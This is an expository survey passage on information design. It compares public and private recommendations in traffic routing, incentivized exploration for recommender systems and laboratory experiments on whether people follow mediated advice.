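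In *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021) require that drivers have no reason to deviate from a message after seeing it. Each driver chooses only one road or other resource. With a small, fixed number of roads, a computer can efficiently find both the best public and the best private scheme, however many drivers there are. With many roads, even getting arbitrarily close to the best public scheme is NP-hard, whichever equilibrium drivers play. How hard it is to find the best private scheme in that case is still open.

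One of their examples has two drivers and three roads. Two of the roads are uncertain, and one of these is good. The good road costs a driver nothing if they use it alone and 1 if both drivers use it. The other uncertain road costs 2, and the third road always costs slightly less than 1.2.

| What the drivers learn | What they do | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Each takes a different uncertain road | 2 |
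| Both learn which road is good | Both take it | 2 |
| Best public message, right 80% of the time | One takes the road it favours, the other takes the third road | about 1.6 |
| Only one learns which road is good | That driver takes it, the other takes the third road | about 1.2 |

The public message can be right at most about 80% of the time, because otherwise the second driver would join the first on the favoured road. The private scheme can give one driver accurate information because the other doesn't receive it.

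If an authority can make only public announcements, whether it should disclose everything depends partly on the shape of the road network. In *Public Signals in Network Congestion Games*, Griesbach, Hoefer and colleagues (2022) study drivers who share a start and a destination, on roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic and whose travel times when empty are uncertain. They prove that full disclosure is always an optimal public signal if the network is *series-parallel*, meaning it can be built by repeatedly joining pieces end to end or side by side. For every other network, there are travel times for which full disclosure isn't optimal. Parallel roads are series-parallel, which is why no public scheme beat full disclosure in the two-road example, though every other one tied with it. Because a grid of city streets has links between routes, it isn't series-parallel.

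Their guarantee also fails if drivers have different options. Suppose half the drivers can use only road 1, the other half can choose between two roads, and there are two equally likely states. In the first state, road 1 takes as many hours as the share of drivers on it, and road 2 takes an hour. In the second, road 1 takes an hour longer than in the first for the same share of drivers, and road 2 takes half an hour. Full disclosure gives an average trip of one hour, because in the first state the drivers with a choice crowd onto road 1 and delay the drivers without one. If the authority says nothing, the drivers with a choice always take road 2, and the average is 52.5 minutes.

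Griesbach and colleagues cite a proof by Bhaskar and others that, on general networks, it is NP-hard to find a public scheme guaranteed to be within any factor below 4/3 of the best. Full disclosure achieves 4/3 without any calculation, as the price-of-anarchy bound implies. However, the hardness proof relies on worst-case networks and about as many states as roads. With two states, the best public scheme is easy to find if drivers' beliefs lead them to only a few different sets of roads. Griesbach and colleagues found only a low two-digit number of sets on a simplified version of the Sioux Falls network, so the calculation may be practical for real cities.

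### Evidence from drivers

Experiments on route choice are better evidence of how people learn than of whether they follow advice. *Improving Urban Mobility* (2022) describes laboratory studies in which people repeatedly chose between two routes and received different kinds of information about the results. A simple reinforcement learning model, in which people return to choices that worked well, reproduced their behaviour. Participants received no route recommendations, so the studies can't show how many people would accept a slower route for the common good.

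The best field evidence comes from a Google trial in ten US cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles (Slashdot, *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose*, 2026). Leading navigation products find a fast route for each user and do not yet route for the whole system, but this trial aimed to make the whole network more efficient (Arora and Kreidieh, *The power of collaboration*, 2026).

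In each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments. They then penalised these segments in the Google Maps algorithm, which moved some trips to other routes with similar travel times. For six months, they switched each whole city between the modified and normal algorithms on alternate days. Randomising individual trips would have been misleading, because drivers who left a busy road would also have sped up the trips in the comparison group.

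The modified algorithm changed the recommended route for fewer than 2% of trips. The median gains were small, but statistically significant:

| Measure | Median change |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | about +2% |
| Fuel consumption rate on the targeted segments | −0.5% to −1.0% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | +0.5% |

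A speed gain of 0.35% saves about six seconds on a half-hour trip. But people who don't use Google Maps benefit too, and Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the algorithm could cut emissions by thousands of tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per city per year. In Atlanta, it moved traffic from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city. Traffic on those roads rose, but they maintained higher average speeds.

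The trial shows that private recommendations to a few drivers can improve traffic for a whole city. It doesn't test the theory of obedient signals, because Google did not announce a rule that drivers could take into account, and the algorithm relied on the alternative routes being nearly as fast, not on drivers' uncertainty. Arora and Kreidieh report speeds and fuel use, but not how many drivers took the suggested routes or how much time those drivers lost.

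No field trial appears to have tested an obedient private scheme, in which drivers do best to follow their recommendations once they know the rule behind them. To test one, a service would have to publish its rule, send the recommendations, and record whether drivers still follow them after several months of comparing their trips with other people's.

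## Recommendations that make people try untested options

A navigation service needs drivers on a road to find out how fast it is, and a restaurant guide learns about a new restaurant only from people who eat there. Each user wants the option that looks best now, but later users gain if some people try the others. Computer scientists call trying uncertain options *exploration* and choosing the current favourite *exploitation*. If a service publishes everything it knows, users may stop exploring too early. Private advice can keep them exploring, even when one user's choice has no direct effect on another's payoff.

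### Two options and a queue

Users arrive one at a time, and each picks A or B once. Option A gives a payoff of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Option B gives a payoff of 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise 0. Chance determines both payoffs before anyone arrives, so everyone who picks the same option gets the same payoff. The average payoff is 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, so the first user picks A.

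Suppose everyone sees the result. If A yielded 0, the second user tries B. If A yielded 1, the second user and everyone afterwards prefer a sure 1 to a gamble that yields 0.5 on average, so nobody tries B. As a result, users miss a better option in 0.6 × 0.25 = 15% of all cases.

*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) gives a general version of this failure. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every user sees all past results, and option A starts with a higher expected payoff than option B, then the chance that nobody ever tries B is at least the gap between those expected payoffs. The proof uses the fact that, on average, new results don't change a Bayesian's expectation. A's expected advantage must have fallen to zero or below by the time somebody tries B, so the cases where nobody does must keep the average equal to the initial gap. Because A's advantage can't exceed 1, the probability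 of those cases must be at least as large as the gap.

Now suppose only the service sees the first result, and it privately advises the second user. It announces that it will recommend B whenever A's result was 0, and two thirds of the time when A's result was 1.

- "B" comes up in 40% of cases with A having paid 0, and in 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of cases with A having paid 1. A user who hears "B" therefore thinks that A is equally likely to pay 0 or 1. Both options are worth 0.5, so the user loses nothing by obeying.
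- A user who hears "A" knows that A paid 1 and takes it.

The second user now tries B 80% of the time instead of 40%. Slivkins's formula for the highest possible rate, (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.5), also gives 80%.

In the remaining 20% of cases, A paid 1 and nobody has tried B. The service can recommend B to the third user in all of these cases, as well as whenever the second user found B better. Half of the third users who get this recommendation are the first to try B, but across all who get it, B is worth 1.25 on average and A only 0.75. From the fourth user on, the service knows both payoffs and recommends the better option.

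| User | Average payoff, all results public | Average payoff, private advice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Fourth and later | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Private advice lowers the second user's payoff by 0.2 and raises the payoff of every user from the fourth onwards by 0.15, so it increases the total payoff if there are at least five users.

Each user's advice must also be hidden from the other users. If the third user could see that the second had heard "A", the third would know that A paid 1 and would refuse to test B. Under this rule, users would then still miss a better B in 5% of cases.

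### The best policy for a queue

In *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014) found the best policy for a queue of this kind. In their model, two options have fixed payoffs, drawn independently from continuous distributions that everyone knows. Users know the designer's rule and their own place in the queue, but not what earlier users chose or received. The designer wants the highest average payoff.

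The first user takes option A, which has the higher average. The designer then compares A's payoff with a rising series of cutoffs. If the payoff is below the first cutoff, the second user tests B. If it lies between the first and second cutoffs, the third user tests B, and so on. Once somebody has tested B, the designer tells everyone which option is better.

A user who is told to choose B may be testing it or may be benefiting from an earlier test. Users will follow the recommendation only if the expected gain in the second case covers the expected loss in the first. The designer tests B first when A's value is low, because the tester then gives up less and B is more likely to turn out better, which also gives later users more reason to trust the advice.

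In one of Kremer and colleagues' examples, option A's payoff is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, and option B's anything from −5 to 5, so they average 2 and 0. If results are public, the second user tries B only if A's payoff was below 0, which happens a sixth of the time. With private advice, the designer can recommend B whenever A's payoff was below 1, which happens twice as often. The user is willing to follow this advice because A's payoff averages 0 in those cases, the same as B's.

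For an endless queue of users, the obedience condition gives cutoffs of about 2.46 for the third user, 3.57 for the fourth and 4.45 for the fifth. The sixth user can test B in all remaining cases. The paper gives 3.23 for the third user and has the fourth test B in all remaining cases, but these figures don't satisfy its own condition. If there are only 100 users, the designer should stop testing when A's reward is more than about 4.07, because too few users remain to make up for the tester's loss.

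Kremer and colleagues prove that the number of users who might have to test is limited, however long the queue. The average loss per user, compared with a designer who could give orders, therefore shrinks in proportion to 1 divided by the number of users. But the method works only if A's reward might be lower than B's average. If A's reward in the first example were always at least 0.5, no recommendation could get anyone to try B.

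Users who don't know their place in the queue are easier to persuade. In the A/B example, if three users each think they are equally likely to be first, second or third, the designer can have the second user test B every time. A user who hears "B" might be the tester, or the third user after B turned out to be worth 2, so B is worth 0.8 on average against 0.6 for A. Kremer and colleagues show that if users consider every position equally likely, the designer can do as well as if it could order users what to choose. If users know only roughly where they stand, such as before, during or after the rush hour, the best policy again uses cutoffs and does better the vaguer their knowledge is. But users then have a reason to find out their position, and a designer worried about that might prefer the policy for users who already know it.

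Paying users can replace some of the secrecy. Kremer and colleagues argue that a designer with a budget should spend all of it on the second user. In the A/B example, a payment of 0.1 would make an uninformed second user willing to test B every time. *Incentivized Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) studies payments when there are infinitely many options and users' feedback may be biased. It gives methods that keep both lost reward and total payments growing more slowly than the number of users.

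### Noisy results and general learning algorithms

*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis, 2015) allows any fixed number of options. Each option's payoff varies from user to user around an unknown average, so one meal, for example, is weak evidence of a restaurant's quality. If the recommender didn't have to persuade users, this would be the *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines. Researchers measure performance by *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option.

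With m options and T users, the method of Mansour and colleagues limits regret to

c_P + c₀ × min((m ÷ Δ) × log T, √(m × T × log T)),

where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best averages, c₀ is a universal constant, and c_P depends only on the users' prior. Good bandit algorithms that can simply choose the options achieve a similar limit without c_P. Obedience therefore adds a cost that doesn't grow with the number of users. But c_P can be arbitrarily large if users are hard to persuade, and in some examples it grows exponentially with the number of options.

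Their method adapts to the results and drops poor options early, and its regret grows with the square root of T, the number of users. Kremer and colleagues had a preliminary method for noisy payoffs, but it fixed the testing schedule in advance, and its regret grew with T to the power 2/3. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret would be 1,000 with the adaptive method and 10,000 with the preliminary one.

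Mansour and colleagues also show how to convert any learning algorithm into one whose advice users want to follow, by hiding each test among many ordinary recommendations. Slivkins describes a simple version for two options, A and B. The first batch of users all take A. After that, the learning algorithm chooses each recommendation with a small probability ε. Otherwise, the designer recommends whichever option looks better given the first batch and earlier tests. Users can't tell which kind of recommendation they got. They follow it if ε is less than a third of B's expected advantage over A, averaged over all cases, with cases where B doesn't look better counted as zero.

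This rule is very cautious. In the A/B example, with payoffs halved to fit the required range of 0 to 1, it allows tests in fewer than one round in 30, whereas the scheme above tested B in two thirds of the cases where A's payoff was 1. The conversion can multiply the algorithm's regret by up to 1 ÷ ε, or thirtyfold here, and the first batch adds more. Designers who know the prior exactly can do much better, but the general rule works with any algorithm.

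No recommendation scheme can get people to try B if results from A can never make B look better than A. Mansour and colleagues give the example of A's quality being unrelated to the gap between the two options. This could happen if A and B are dishes from the same kitchen, and a disappointing A lowers expectations of B by the same amount.

Full disclosure is sometimes enough, with no recommendation scheme. Slivkins cites several studies in which it works well because users' tastes are diverse enough that they try different options on their own. These studies also make strong assumptions about payoffs.

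### New products

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) studies how strongly a recommender should promote a new product, such as a film. New users arrive all the time. A good film is worth 1 to each viewer and a bad one 0, and watching costs c. Everyone starts with the same belief p₀ that the film is good. If p₀ is below c, nobody watches without encouragement.

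The recommender learns from its own research and from viewers. If the film is good, conclusive good news may arrive at any moment, and it arrives sooner when more people watch. Bad films never produce such news, so silence gradually lowers the recommender's belief, p. Once good news arrives, the recommender tells everyone to watch. Before that, it can privately recommend the film to a random share of users, which Che and Hörner call "spam". Users will obey as long as that share is at most

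(1 − c) × (p₀ − p) ÷ ((1 − p₀) × (c − p)).

At launch, p equals p₀ and the share is zero, because users know that good news can't have arrived yet. As time passes, a recommendation is more likely to reflect real news, so the recommender can hide more unjustified ones among the justified ones. If p₀ is 1/2 and c is 2/3, the largest share is 15% when the recommender's belief has fallen to 0.45 and 25% when it has fallen to 0.40. Eventually the film looks too unpromising to test, and the recommender stops making unjustified recommendations. With the other values in Che and Hörner's illustration, this happens at a belief of 0.35, when the share has reached 31%.

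A recommender that could order people to watch would stop at the same belief but reach it about three times faster. Under full transparency, nobody would watch before good news arrived, so viewers would contribute nothing. The recommender's own research also matters, because without it there could be no news at first and people would have no reason to trust any recommendation. Che and Hörner give the example of the music service Pandora, which pays musicologists to classify songs.

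The results are worse if recommendations are public and stay visible. If the recommender promotes the film to only some users, everyone can see that no good news has arrived. The recommender must start promoting the film to everyone at a random moment, so that users can't tell whether news prompted the campaign. In the same illustration, if no news arrives, the campaign has only a 31% chance of ever starting. Che and Hörner prove that users explore more slowly on average than with private recommendations, and that welfare is lower. But if users see only the current recommendation, a public system can do almost as well as a private one. To reach one user in seven, it can divide each short period into seven parts and promote the film during one of them, chosen at random.

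Private advice also loses its advantage if the recommender can't tell how costly watching is for each user. Che and Hörner report that when these hidden costs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the recommender does best by telling everyone the truth. This fits Kolotilin and colleagues' finding that tailoring advice to what people report about themselves works no better than a public signal.

Che and Hörner assume that the recommender aims to serve users' welfare, and they defend this assumption for services funded by subscriptions. A seller may have other aims. Peitz and Sobolev (2025), in *Inflated Recommendations*, study a monopolist that makes personalised purchase recommendations to customers with different tastes, and find conditions under which its recommendations reduce welfare.

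### Users who know more, or believe different things

The schemes so far rely on the designer knowing what users know, but a driver might hear about a delay on the radio, and a diner might have a friend who has already tried the restaurant. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) considers users who each have an even chance of privately seeing all past results. If the designer knows who has seen them, it can give those users honest advice and recommend untested options to the rest. If it doesn't, it may be unable to find any exploratory recommendation that every user would follow.

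The designer can still make progress by accepting that some users will ignore the recommendations. In the A/B example, suppose that half the users privately know the past results. If the service keeps its original rule, informed users ignore the advice to try B after A gave a reward of 1, but uninformed users still follow it, so the second user tries B in 60% of cases instead of 80%. The service can recommend B to each later user until somebody tries it, which halves the number of cases where B is untested each time. Chakarov and colleagues prove that in a similar example, with richer messages and users who only avoid clearly inferior options, average lost reward can shrink towards zero. They also show that no messages achieve this in some other cases.

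A designer may also not know users' priors. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) shows that this needn't matter if users are unsure of their place in the sequence. The argument uses *swap regret*, which measures how much better the whole sequence of choices would have been if, for instance, every "B" had been replaced by "A". A user who is told "B" and could be anywhere in the sequence should switch only if switching would help on average across all the times "B" is recommended. An algorithm with little swap regret therefore gives advice that is nearly always worth following, whatever the user believes about the options.

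Users' beliefs can contradict one another, and the options can change slowly over time. But each user must think that every option has a reasonable chance of being the best, and must be sufficiently unsure of their place in the order of arrival. In Ramalingam and colleagues' example, the 113,495th customer would need to be uncertain by about 500 places either way, which is plausible for a large website. The guarantee is approximate, so a user might still gain slightly by ignoring a recommendation.

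### Who pays for the test

Real services test options through their users. Kremer and colleagues report that a cofounder of Waze, the navigation app, said it sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. They note that Waze has to limit how often it does this, or drivers will leave. Researchers have also proposed that search engines randomly move new pages up their results, and Che and Hörner's theory implies that they should do so only rarely. These examples don't show that people would accept the advice if they knew the exact rule behind it.

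One objection is that testers give up some of their own expected payoff to benefit other people. In the A/B example, if A was worth 1 and the second user hears "B", the service knowingly steers that user away from a sure 1 towards a gamble worth 0.5 on average. In TSE's *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), Hörner discusses systems that serve people better collectively but put more strain on some of them.

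Mansour and colleagues argue that testing doesn't lower anyone's expected payoff, because each user could ignore the advice and choose the option that looked best beforehand. They say this makes their approach fairer, in some settings, than paying people to try options. In a medical trial, for example, money doesn't fully make up for a bad outcome, and payments may attract mainly poorer patients, which also distorts the results.

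The reply is correct given what the user knows, but the service decides what the user knows. The second user averages 0.6 under private advice, the same as with no service, and would average 0.8 if the service published the first result. The user has no reason to ignore the advice, but does have a reason to want a more open service. This complaint is weaker if the same people use the service many times, because they then usually benefit from earlier tests.

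The reply also assumes that users understand the odds, trust the designer to keep to its rule, and care only about their expected payoff. Slivkins notes that real people may dislike being singled out for a test or refuse advice that comes without evidence. Such a user can be worse off after following the advice, even if the expected payoff was calculated correctly.

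## Laboratory tests of private and public recommendations

Obedience conditions assume that people can work out what a recommendation implies and will follow it whenever they gain even slightly from doing so. Ziegler tested these assumptions in two experiments on the two-firm investment game, with 792 participants in all, and publicly registered the hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand.

### The investment game with real players

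Two participants choose at the same time whether to invest, and the state is good or bad with equal odds. Staying out always pays 170 points, and a point is worth five cents. The payoff from investing depends on the state and on the other participant's choice.

| | Invests alone | Both invest |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, good state | 180 | 210 |
| Complements, bad state | 70 | 100 |
| Substitutes, good state | 260 | 210 |
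| Substitutes, bad state | 70 | 20 |

In the earlier notation, x is 0.1 and ε is 0.3 with complements, and x is 0.9 and ε is −0.5 with substitutes. Each participant's choice affects the other much more here than when ε was 0.1 or −0.1, so whether messages are public or private should also matter more.

In the first experiment, a computer played the designer. When the state was good, it always recommended investing. When the state was bad, it sent both participants the same message under the public scheme and told at most one of them to invest under the private scheme. The table shows how often each participant was told to invest in the bad state at three levels of aggressiveness.

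| Level | Complements, public | Complements, private | Substitutes, public | Substitutes, private | Gain from following "invest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 19% | 14% | 10% | 14% | about 22 points |
| Sender-optimal | 48% | 34% | 23% | 34% | 4 to 5 points |
| Too aggressive | 71% | 48% | 32% | 48% | a loss of 5 to 6 points |

The last column assumes that the other participant follows the advice. Ziegler kept this gain nearly equal across each row, so at the first two levels, people who care only about their average earnings should follow the advice equally often under all four schemes. Investment should still differ because the schemes recommend investing at different rates. At the sender-optimal level with complements, participants should invest 74% of the time under public messages and 67% under private ones. With substitutes, they should invest 62% and 67% of the time, respectively.

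The experiment ran online in March 2021 with 432 people from university subject pools in Amsterdam and Munich. Each person played one of the two games and received either public or private messages, with 108 participants in each combination. They played 20 periods at each level, and the computer redrew the pairs within groups of six every period. The screen always showed the rule behind the messages, and after each period participants learned the state and both recommendations.

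### How often people followed the advice

Participants followed 90% of recommendations at the cautious level, 78% at the sender-optimal level and 66% at the level where obeying loses money. These figures include responses to the message "stay out", which almost everyone obeyed. The next table covers the first two levels. The observed figures in it are approximate because they combine Ziegler's overall averages with estimated differences between the treatments.

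| | Predicted investment | Observed investment | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements, private | 62% | 40% | 78% |
| Complements, public | 67% | 48% | 81% |
| Substitutes, private | 62% | 50% | 86% |
| Substitutes, public | 58% | 50% | 91% |

Obedience conditions predicted fairly well when people would follow advice, but the cutoff was less sharp than in the theory. People already followed less often when the gain from doing so shrank from 22 points to four or five, probably because many of them disliked risk. As a result, although the sender-optimal schemes recommended investing more often, they produced no more investment than the cautious ones, which left participants a clear gain.

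The bad equilibrium that complements allow, in which nobody ever invests, rarely appeared. Even at the sender-optimal level, only 4% of groups invested in three or fewer of the 20 periods on average. Doubts about the other participant still seem to have reduced obedience. If one partner in five ignores the message "invest", the gain from obeying it under the sender-optimal private scheme falls from 4.5 points to zero with complements. With substitutes it rises to about 12 points, because investing alone in the good state then earns more. Participants followed advice about eight percentage points less often with complements.

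Public messages did better relative to private ones than theory predicts. Across all three levels, public messages raised investment by 9 percentage points more than private messages with complements, against a predicted 3. With substitutes, the two channels tied, although theory predicts a 4-point lead for private messages. Ziegler found no statistically significant difference between the two games in how far public messages exceeded the prediction. At the sender-optimal level alone, public messages led by about 9 points with complements, against a predicted 8, and trailed by 1 point with substitutes, against a predicted 7.

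The two schemes tied because people followed public advice about 5 points more often. This cancelled out the private scheme's advantage of being able to say "invest" more often. When asked at the end of the experiment how often they thought others followed each kind of message, participants correctly answered that others followed public advice more often.

### Why private advice fell short

Public and private schemes carry different risks, so Ziegler checked whether risk explained the preference for public advice. Participants chose between a safe payment and a lottery with the same odds and payoffs as following "invest", with no other person involved. About 86% took the lottery at the cautious level, 44% at the sender-optimal level and 12% at the aggressive level. Lotteries based on public schemes were no more popular than those based on private ones, so the preference for public advice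 arises only when another person's choice matters.

Ziegler proposes two causes, neither of which was part of the preregistered analysis. One is that private advice is harder to understand, because participants have to work out what the other might have heard, and this makes their behaviour noisier. Participants averaged about 5.5 mistakes in a quiz about the public schemes and 6.7 in one about the private schemes. Choices also varied less within groups that received public messages. Private messages led by 5 points with substitutes in the groups whose choices varied less, as predicted, while public messages did better in the groups whose choices varied more.

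The quiz is the best evidence for this explanation because participants took it before they played. The other two results are less informative than they look. Following advice is a yes-or-no choice, so its variance depends only on how often people do it. The standard deviation is 0.35 at a rate of 86% and 0.29 at 91%. The measured gap between private and public groups was 0.055, so it may reflect little more than the difference in how often they followed advice. Sorting groups by variance also largely sorts them by how often they followed advice.

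Ziegler argues that noise makes private advice less worth following because participants can't count on one another. This explanation works for complements, but with substitutes a partner who ignores "invest" makes investing more attractive, as in the calculation above. Confusion could still lower obedience with substitutes if people misunderstood their own messages.

The other proposed cause is that people dislike being the only one to get bad advice. Under the private schemes, a participant misled into investing in the bad state always has a partner who was told to stay out. Ziegler compared people who got bad advice in their first period under a new scheme with people who didn't. In later periods, those who got bad advice invested about 12 percentage points less often than the others under private schemes, but only about 1 point less often under public schemes, where both participants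 get the same bad advice.

This evidence is stronger because chance decided who got bad advice. The size of the loss can't explain the result either. With substitutes, a misled participant loses 100 points by investing alone and 150 if both invest, yet people reacted more to the smaller loss. A wish to get the same message as everyone else also seems an unlikely explanation, since participants who heard "stay out" in the bad state didn't become less obedient under private schemes.

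But the comparison doesn't show what people felt or thought after losing alone. They may have resented the unequal treatment, or they may have concluded that the advice was unreliable. Ziegler also used a separate task to measure how much each participant disliked unequal payoffs, but this dislike did not explain why people followed public advice more.

A rough calculation in the paper attributes 61% of the advantage of public recommendations to noise and the rest to bad advice. Only 16% of participants got bad advice in the first period, which limits how much bad advice can explain. The split is very uncertain because the estimate behind the 61% is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

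The experiment also can't separate the effects of secrecy from those of unequal treatment. In the bad state, its private schemes never advise both participants to invest. Testing a private scheme that sometimes misled both, or a public one that advised only one participant to invest, would help show which one matters.

### When people choose the scheme

In the second experiment, held in person in August and September 2022, 120 participants replaced the computer as senders and 240 were receivers. A sender earned 90 points per period plus 100 for each receiver who invested, and the receivers knew this. Each period, the sender picked one of the six schemes for the game, and the receivers saw which one.

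Senders chose public messages in 55% of periods. The rate was about 66% with complements and 44% with substitutes, a difference in the direction theory recommends. Senders could see how receivers in their group had responded to each scheme so far, which probably helped them adjust.

Senders were less good at judging how hard to push. Their median choice was the sender-optimal level, and with substitutes they chose the aggressive level most often. Based on what receivers said they expected from one another, senders would have got more investment by being more cautious. Senders thought moving from the cautious to the aggressive level would lower obedience by 6 percentage points, while receivers expected 17. In experiments where senders can't commit to a rule, they usually tell the truth more often than self-interest would suggest. Ziegler suggests that a rule that misleads people only some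 of the time may make senders feel less responsible.

The second experiment partly replicates the first. Receivers followed advice slightly less often when a person had chosen the scheme, but they again expected others to follow public messages more. Their actual choices are harder to compare because senders tended to pick schemes that had worked in their own group. Investment was about 5 percentage points higher under public schemes in both games.

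### Advice about the other player alone

Other experiments use the game of chicken, which has no uncertain state. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2007), both drivers earn 39 points if they both swerve and 3 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver earns 9 and the other earns 48. A quarter of the time, a mediator tells both drivers to swerve, and the rest of the time it tells only one of them to. If both obey, each averages 31.1 points, compared with 28.5 from a public coin toss over who swerves.

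People followed about 80% of the recommendations but were reluctant to follow some of them, possibly in part because of the payoffs. A driver told to swerve expects 21 points from either swerving or going straight, so any suspicion that the other driver might swerve against advice makes going straight better.

Participants followed the advice when they played against robots that always followed it. To test whether this was only because people don't mind exploiting or losing to a machine, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which other people received the robots' earnings, and participants still followed the advice. They conclude that people had disobeyed because they doubted that others would follow the advice, and that concern for others' payoffs played no part.

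*Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) tested whether people would follow every scheme that satisfies obedience, including one that leaves them worse off. The 192 participants played 20 rounds of chicken with recommendations and 20 without. Each driver earned 7 if both swerved and 0 if neither did. If only one swerved, that driver earned 3 and the other earned 9. Each participant saw one of four schemes. The last column of the table shows how often choices would match the recommendations if people ignored them and played the game's symmetric equilibrium.

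| What the mediator recommends | Payoff if both obey | Satisfies obedience? | Advice followed | Matches if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve 1/3 of the time, otherwise one | 6.33 | yes | 73% | 53% |
| Exactly one swerves, by a fair coin | 6.00 | yes | 67% | 50% |
| One swerves 80% of the time, otherwise neither | 4.80 | yes | 54% | 48% |
| Both swerve 80% of the time, otherwise one | 6.80 | no | 60% | 58% |

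The third scheme is an equilibrium, but it pays less than the 5.4 that players would average without advice, and people mostly ignored it. They also ignored the last one, which pays the most if everyone obeys, because a driver told to swerve would do better by going straight. Participants therefore followed advice reliably only if it satisfied obedience and raised their expected payoff above what they would get without it. This is a problem for persuasion schemes that satisfy obedience but leave receivers no better off than they would be without advice.

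The scheme with the highest theoretical payoff among those that satisfy obedience didn't earn people more in practice. Average payoffs were 5.44 under that scheme, 5.65 under the coin toss and 5.39 without advice, and the differences between the schemes weren't statistically significant. The coin toss is in effect a public message, because each driver can infer what the other heard. The first scheme gave private advice, which people didn't follow closely enough to earn the higher theoretical payoff.

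Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, compared the two kinds of advice more directly. They chose the payoffs in the game of chicken so that a public coin toss and a private scheme both give each player 14 points on average, the most that any obedient scheme can give. Participants followed 78% of the public recommendations and 72% of the private ones. The gap is about the same size as Ziegler's but is not statistically significant. With only six independent groups of eight people per scheme, a gap that small would have been hard to detect.

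Participants told to swerve obeyed significantly more often under the public scheme (88%) than under the private one (75%). A driver who disobeys this advice loses 9 points under the public scheme, because the other driver has certainly been told to go straight. Under the private scheme, the loss averages only 3 points. Drivers told to go straight lose 3 points by disobeying under either scheme, and they obeyed at similar rates, 69% and 65%. The size of the loss may therefore explain much of the difference in this experiment, even if participants had no dislike of private advice. It can't explain Ziegler's result, where the gain from obeying was nearly the same for public and private messages.

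Unequal payoffs can make people disobey recommendations even when each player knows what the other was told. *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations* (Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal, 2018) uses games in which two players earn nothing unless they choose different actions. A computer randomly recommends the larger payoff to one player and the smaller to the other. The payoffs are 13 and 1 in one version and 13 and 7 in another. Players told to take the larger payoff nearly always obeyed. Those told to take the smaller one obeyed less often when the gap was wider or when they had less to lose by disobeying.

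In their model, a player loses α points' worth of satisfaction for each point by which the other player is ahead. Both players get nothing if either refuses the recommendation, so a player offered the smaller payoff n while the other gets M follows it only if n − α × (M − n) is at least zero. With payoffs of 13 and 7, only a player with α above 7/6 refuses, but with payoffs of 13 and 1, anyone with α above 1/12 does.

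This seems to conflict with Cason and Sharma's conclusion that concern for others' payoffs doesn't matter, but the two experiments measured different things. In Anbarcı and colleagues' experiment, refusing could mean giving up as little as one point, and some people did so to avoid an unfair outcome. Cason and Sharma used a game in which doubts about the other driver were enough to change a player's decision. Ziegler's participants had both reasons to hesitate, since following private advice meant relying on someone else while risking a loss that the other person would not share.

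Bone and colleagues conclude from their review of the literature that people usually follow advice that forms a correlated equilibrium and don't follow advice that doesn't. That literature also includes Friedman and colleagues' *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium* (2022). Bone and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta in which players did not commit in advance to a mediator's plan. Some theoretical results on routing require drivers to make this kind of commitment.

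### Small groups and small sums

All of these experiments tested advice to two people at a time. A traffic service advises thousands, and at that scale the two explanations for the weakness of private advice could lead to different predictions. The resentment that Ziegler's participants may have felt could be weaker in a driver sent down the slower road, because a third of the city might lose out too. Other people's mistakes also average out in a crowd, which makes the total traffic easier to predict than one partner's choice. But it is harder to work out what a private message implies about thousands of other drivers than about one. Ziegler lists larger audiences among the open questions.

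The stakes were also small. Ziegler paid participants for two randomly chosen periods, and average earnings were about 26 euros. In a period that counted, the gain from following sender-optimal advice was about 22 cents, while being misled alone cost 5 euros. A company deciding on a factory has more reason to study the rule behind its advice, but it may be less willing to take a risk for a small gain. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

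Ziegler's participants had better conditions for following advice than most people do. They saw the exact rule behind the advice in every period, passed a quiz on it and found out afterwards whether the advice had been good. Users of a navigation app rarely learn its rule or find out how long the other route would have taken. Ziegler suggests testing whether people can learn a hidden rule through repeated experience.

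Ziegler's designer also wanted investment in every state, so its interests conflicted with the receivers' half the time. A traffic authority that wants to cut everyone's travel time shares more interests with the people it advises. Ziegler notes that public and private messages still need testing in such cases.

Ziegler also didn't test the scheme with a leading firm. That scheme may suit a designer who can't count on a good equilibrium when choices are complements.

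## Sharing, mistrust and unequal treatment

Ziegler's participants couldn't compare messages, and their screens always showed the exact rule behind the advice. Outside the experiment, people forward messages to friends, wonder whether a service follows its rule, and have their own beliefs about how often a road is blocked. Each of these can weaken a private scheme, some much more than others.

### When messages travel

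Two firms can undo the private scheme completely by comparing messages, but with a crowd of drivers the authority has some leeway. In the two-road example with x = 0.8, the authority sends 65% of drivers to road 1 on bad days and 25% on good days. Suppose ten drivers pool their messages and call the day bad if at least five of them were told "road 1". They are right 91% of the time. A driver who knew for certain whether the day was good or bad would take road 1 on bad days and road 2 on good ones, averaging 2.20 hours instead of 2.315 and saving about seven minutes.

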